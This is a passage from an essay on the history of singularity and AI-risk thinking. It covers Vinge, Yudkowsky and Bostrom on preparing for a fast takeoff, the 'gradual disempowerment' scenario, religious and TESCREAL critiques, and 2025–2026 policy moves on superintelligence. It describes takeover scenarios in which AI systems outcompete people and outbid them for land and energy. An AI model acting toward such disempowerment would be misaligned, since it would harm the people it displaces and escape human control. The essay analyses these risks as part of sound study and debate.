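If people get only one attempt, they have to prepare for it, as Vinge cautiously argued. He thought people were free to set "initial conditions" that would make the outcome less hostile. But he compared the singularity to an avalanche, which can start from something small, and people might not know where to push. He had hoped that intelligence amplification would prove clearly safer than AI, but found some of his own proposals frightening. He wrote that evolution has taught people to compete to the death, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human.

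Yudkowsky turned preparation into a research programme. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the Singularity Institute's aim as reducing the risk that an intelligence explosion ends in catastrophe. Yudkowsky argued, with his example of Gandhi and the pill, that a self-improving AI tends to keep the goals it starts with. If so, its designers must choose those goals carefully before it first improves itself.

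Bostrom asked in similar terms how people could set up the starting conditions to make an intelligence explosion survivable, and whether they could achieve "a controlled detonation". In his account, humanity's one advantage over the gorillas is that it makes the first move.

People can have reason to prepare for a fast takeoff even if they are unsure it will happen. *On the difference between AI research speed and AI capabilities speed* quotes an argument from Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. He thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, but said that a strategy should not leave people worse off if no jump occurred. He was more worried about strategies that were designed for slow progress and would fail catastrophically if the first AI to cross the threshold determined the outcome. If the chance of a fast takeoff is only 10%, a plan that relies on correcting mistakes as they appear still has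 at least a 10% chance of failing completely, while early research that proves unnecessary wastes some money and a few researchers' careers.

Goertzel wrote that formal arguments of this kind showed that the worst case would be terrible, but that in informal discussion people often treated them as if they showed it was likely. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that people doing early research may prepare for the wrong kind of machine. In 2015 Goertzel noted that mathematicians at MIRI had begun proving theorems inspired by Yudkowsky's ideas, but that none yet had practical implications. Modern language models have since given researchers real systems to study, which makes gradual learning more useful than it seemed in 2008.

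By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares no longer expected researchers to find a solution in time. They called on governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, using a version of the argument that had begun as a reason to do research early.

### Losing control slowly

Other researchers have argued that humanity could lose control without a decisive moment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI improves in small steps and people lose their influence because companies, governments and cultures stop needing them. This happens without any machine turning against its makers or any group of machines coordinating to seize power.

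The argument is that institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human work and thought, which limits how badly they can treat people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour, so businesses need people as both customers and workers.

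If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that dependence weakens. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that does not. A state that collects most of its taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. People also stop learning skills they expect machines to take over, which makes them easier to replace. Efforts to protect people in one area face pressure from another, because companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

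Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence over the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs.

People could easily overlook the first outcome. Suppose people direct 95% of economic activity and AI systems direct 5%. The human part grows by 1% a year and the AI part by 10%. After fifty years the human part is 64% larger, so with a stable population people are richer than ever, but they direct only 21% of the economy. World growth stays below 10% a year throughout, far short of the 30% threshold for explosive growth.

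This argument assumes machines that outperform people in almost every role, so it depends on something like human-level AI. It does not need a single superintelligence or the acceleration claim, though faster change would give lawmakers less time to adapt. Vinge had quoted Drexler's remark that governments with advanced nanotechnology might "simply decide that they no longer need citizens". This closely resembles Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, but they present theirs as an alternative to sudden takeovers like Bostrom's, and one similar sentence is not enough to show that they took the idea from Drexler or Vinge.

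The philosopher Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that such scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as strikes, new political movements and revolt. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI. The European Union, China and the United States also have such different laws and institutions that disempowerment is unlikely to follow the same course everywhere.

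Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and resist, and answer that the pressures in different areas reinforce one another. They may underestimate how hard people would fight. But Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, so his examples show only that people would resist, not that they would succeed.

Jedlička also gives "singularity" a new meaning with the *social* singularity, an abrupt break in society that happens because people expect a technological one. He compares it to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and so make it fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs or their country's independence may start a conflict before any machine can do either. The forecast could therefore be dangerous even if it is false, as in Vinge's arms race.

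### Is it religion in technical dress?

Several of Vinge's commentators in 1998 compared the singularity to religion, although most were somewhat sympathetic to the idea. The novelist David Brin placed it in a tradition he called techno-transcendentalism, the hope of reaching a higher state through knowledge and skill. His earlier examples included Marxism, eugenics, nuclear power and space colonies. He wrote that such dreams often came with contempt for existing society. Brin still thought a singularity highly likely, because weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that humanity would otherwise destroy itself.

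Max More wrote that the idea of the singularity combined technological excitement with "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes". He thought this was a reason to examine it carefully, since people are less critical of what they want to believe. In a complaint that Damien Broderick quoted in his comment, Sandberg said that people who claim nobody can predict anything after the singularity end all further inquiry, just as believers do when they appeal to the will of God. People who make this claim may also come to feel helpless.

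Vinge accepted part of this. He suspected that his interest came from a hope that logic and technology would meet "some kind of inner needs", and he thought researchers who denied having such biases were deceiving themselves. He noted that Yudkowsky had presented the singularity as both good and inevitable, a combination found in many of the most successful ideologies. But he added that such claims are sometimes true, and that the remedy was to compare the scenarios with events as they unfolded.

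Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, developed the comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He found the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses in popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil. In this pattern, writers divide the world into good and bad, feel trapped in its limits, and expect a perfect new world where people have new bodies. The pattern fits Kurzweil's merger with machines quite well but fits Wiener's bottle factory badly, because in Wiener's example nobody is saved and the remedy is to specify the purpose properly.

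The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a more political criticism in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). Their acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements overlap, inherit ideas from twentieth-century eugenics, and drive the race to build general AI while existing systems harm people with little power. They recommend building systems that have a defined purpose and that engineers can test.

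Part of this history is well documented. Many of the people concerned belonged to the same mailing list, and Good suggested breeding people for genius if machines fell short. But the acronym also groups people who want to build superintelligence quickly with people who want to ban it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude, much as Gebru and Torres do, that companies should not be building general AI, but for entirely different reasons. The recommendation to build testable systems is sensible regardless of who first imagined the alternative.

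The usual reply to these critics, like Yudkowsky's answer to Horgan, is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Johannes Kepler was looking for divine harmony when he found a correct law of planetary motion. But people who share a background and the same hopes can also share a mistake. Turing and Wiener came to worry about control without belonging to any singularity movement, so their agreement supports that worry, though not the prediction of a rapid explosion or a date.

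It is harder to show that the association with religion and science fiction damaged the field's reputation. The researchers who told MIRI that its old name sounded partisan are some evidence, as is Bostrom's decision to avoid the word "singularity". Goertzel recalled that people used to call him "nuts" for working on general AI, but by 2015 they were likely to ask whether Stephen Hawking was worried about it. He credited Bostrom with making readers take seriously themes that would normally "reek of SF". But AI had also improved a great deal by then, and nobody has separated the effect of better technology from that of more respectable language.

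### The words that reached politics

In June 2025, Altman brought back the older vocabulary in his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, writing that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He draws on Vinge's unpredictable future, Good's self-improving machines and Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines, but rejects the sudden break that made Vinge's forecast so alarming. He still expects superintelligence, but thinks the singularity will happen "bit by bit", with each wonder soon becoming routine. He also still says that people must solve the alignment problem by making AI systems reliably do what people want over the long term.

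The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. It mentions neither a singularity nor an intelligence explosion. This probably made it easier for people with very different beliefs to sign, since they could support the ban without any opinion about how fast the economy would grow after superintelligence was built. The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

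The speed of AI progress became part of the debate again in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, the current technical term for Good's feedback loop, "is starting to happen across the industry". ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) describes his three proposals: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. These proposals make most sense if slower progress gives people more time to find and correct mistakes, so they depend on the second of the four arguments.

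Governments have adopted the word "superintelligence", usually written as two words. After presidents Trump and Xi met, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). In early October, Trump named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026).

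There is limited evidence that these names come from Bostrom's book. Altman recommended it on his blog in 2015, but the politicians' wording only resembles Bostrom's, and they had a closer source in the AI companies, some of which had put the word in the names of their laboratories. Governments also may not mean what Bostrom meant by the word. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could put all of these in place without anyone deciding whether its systems exceed human ability.
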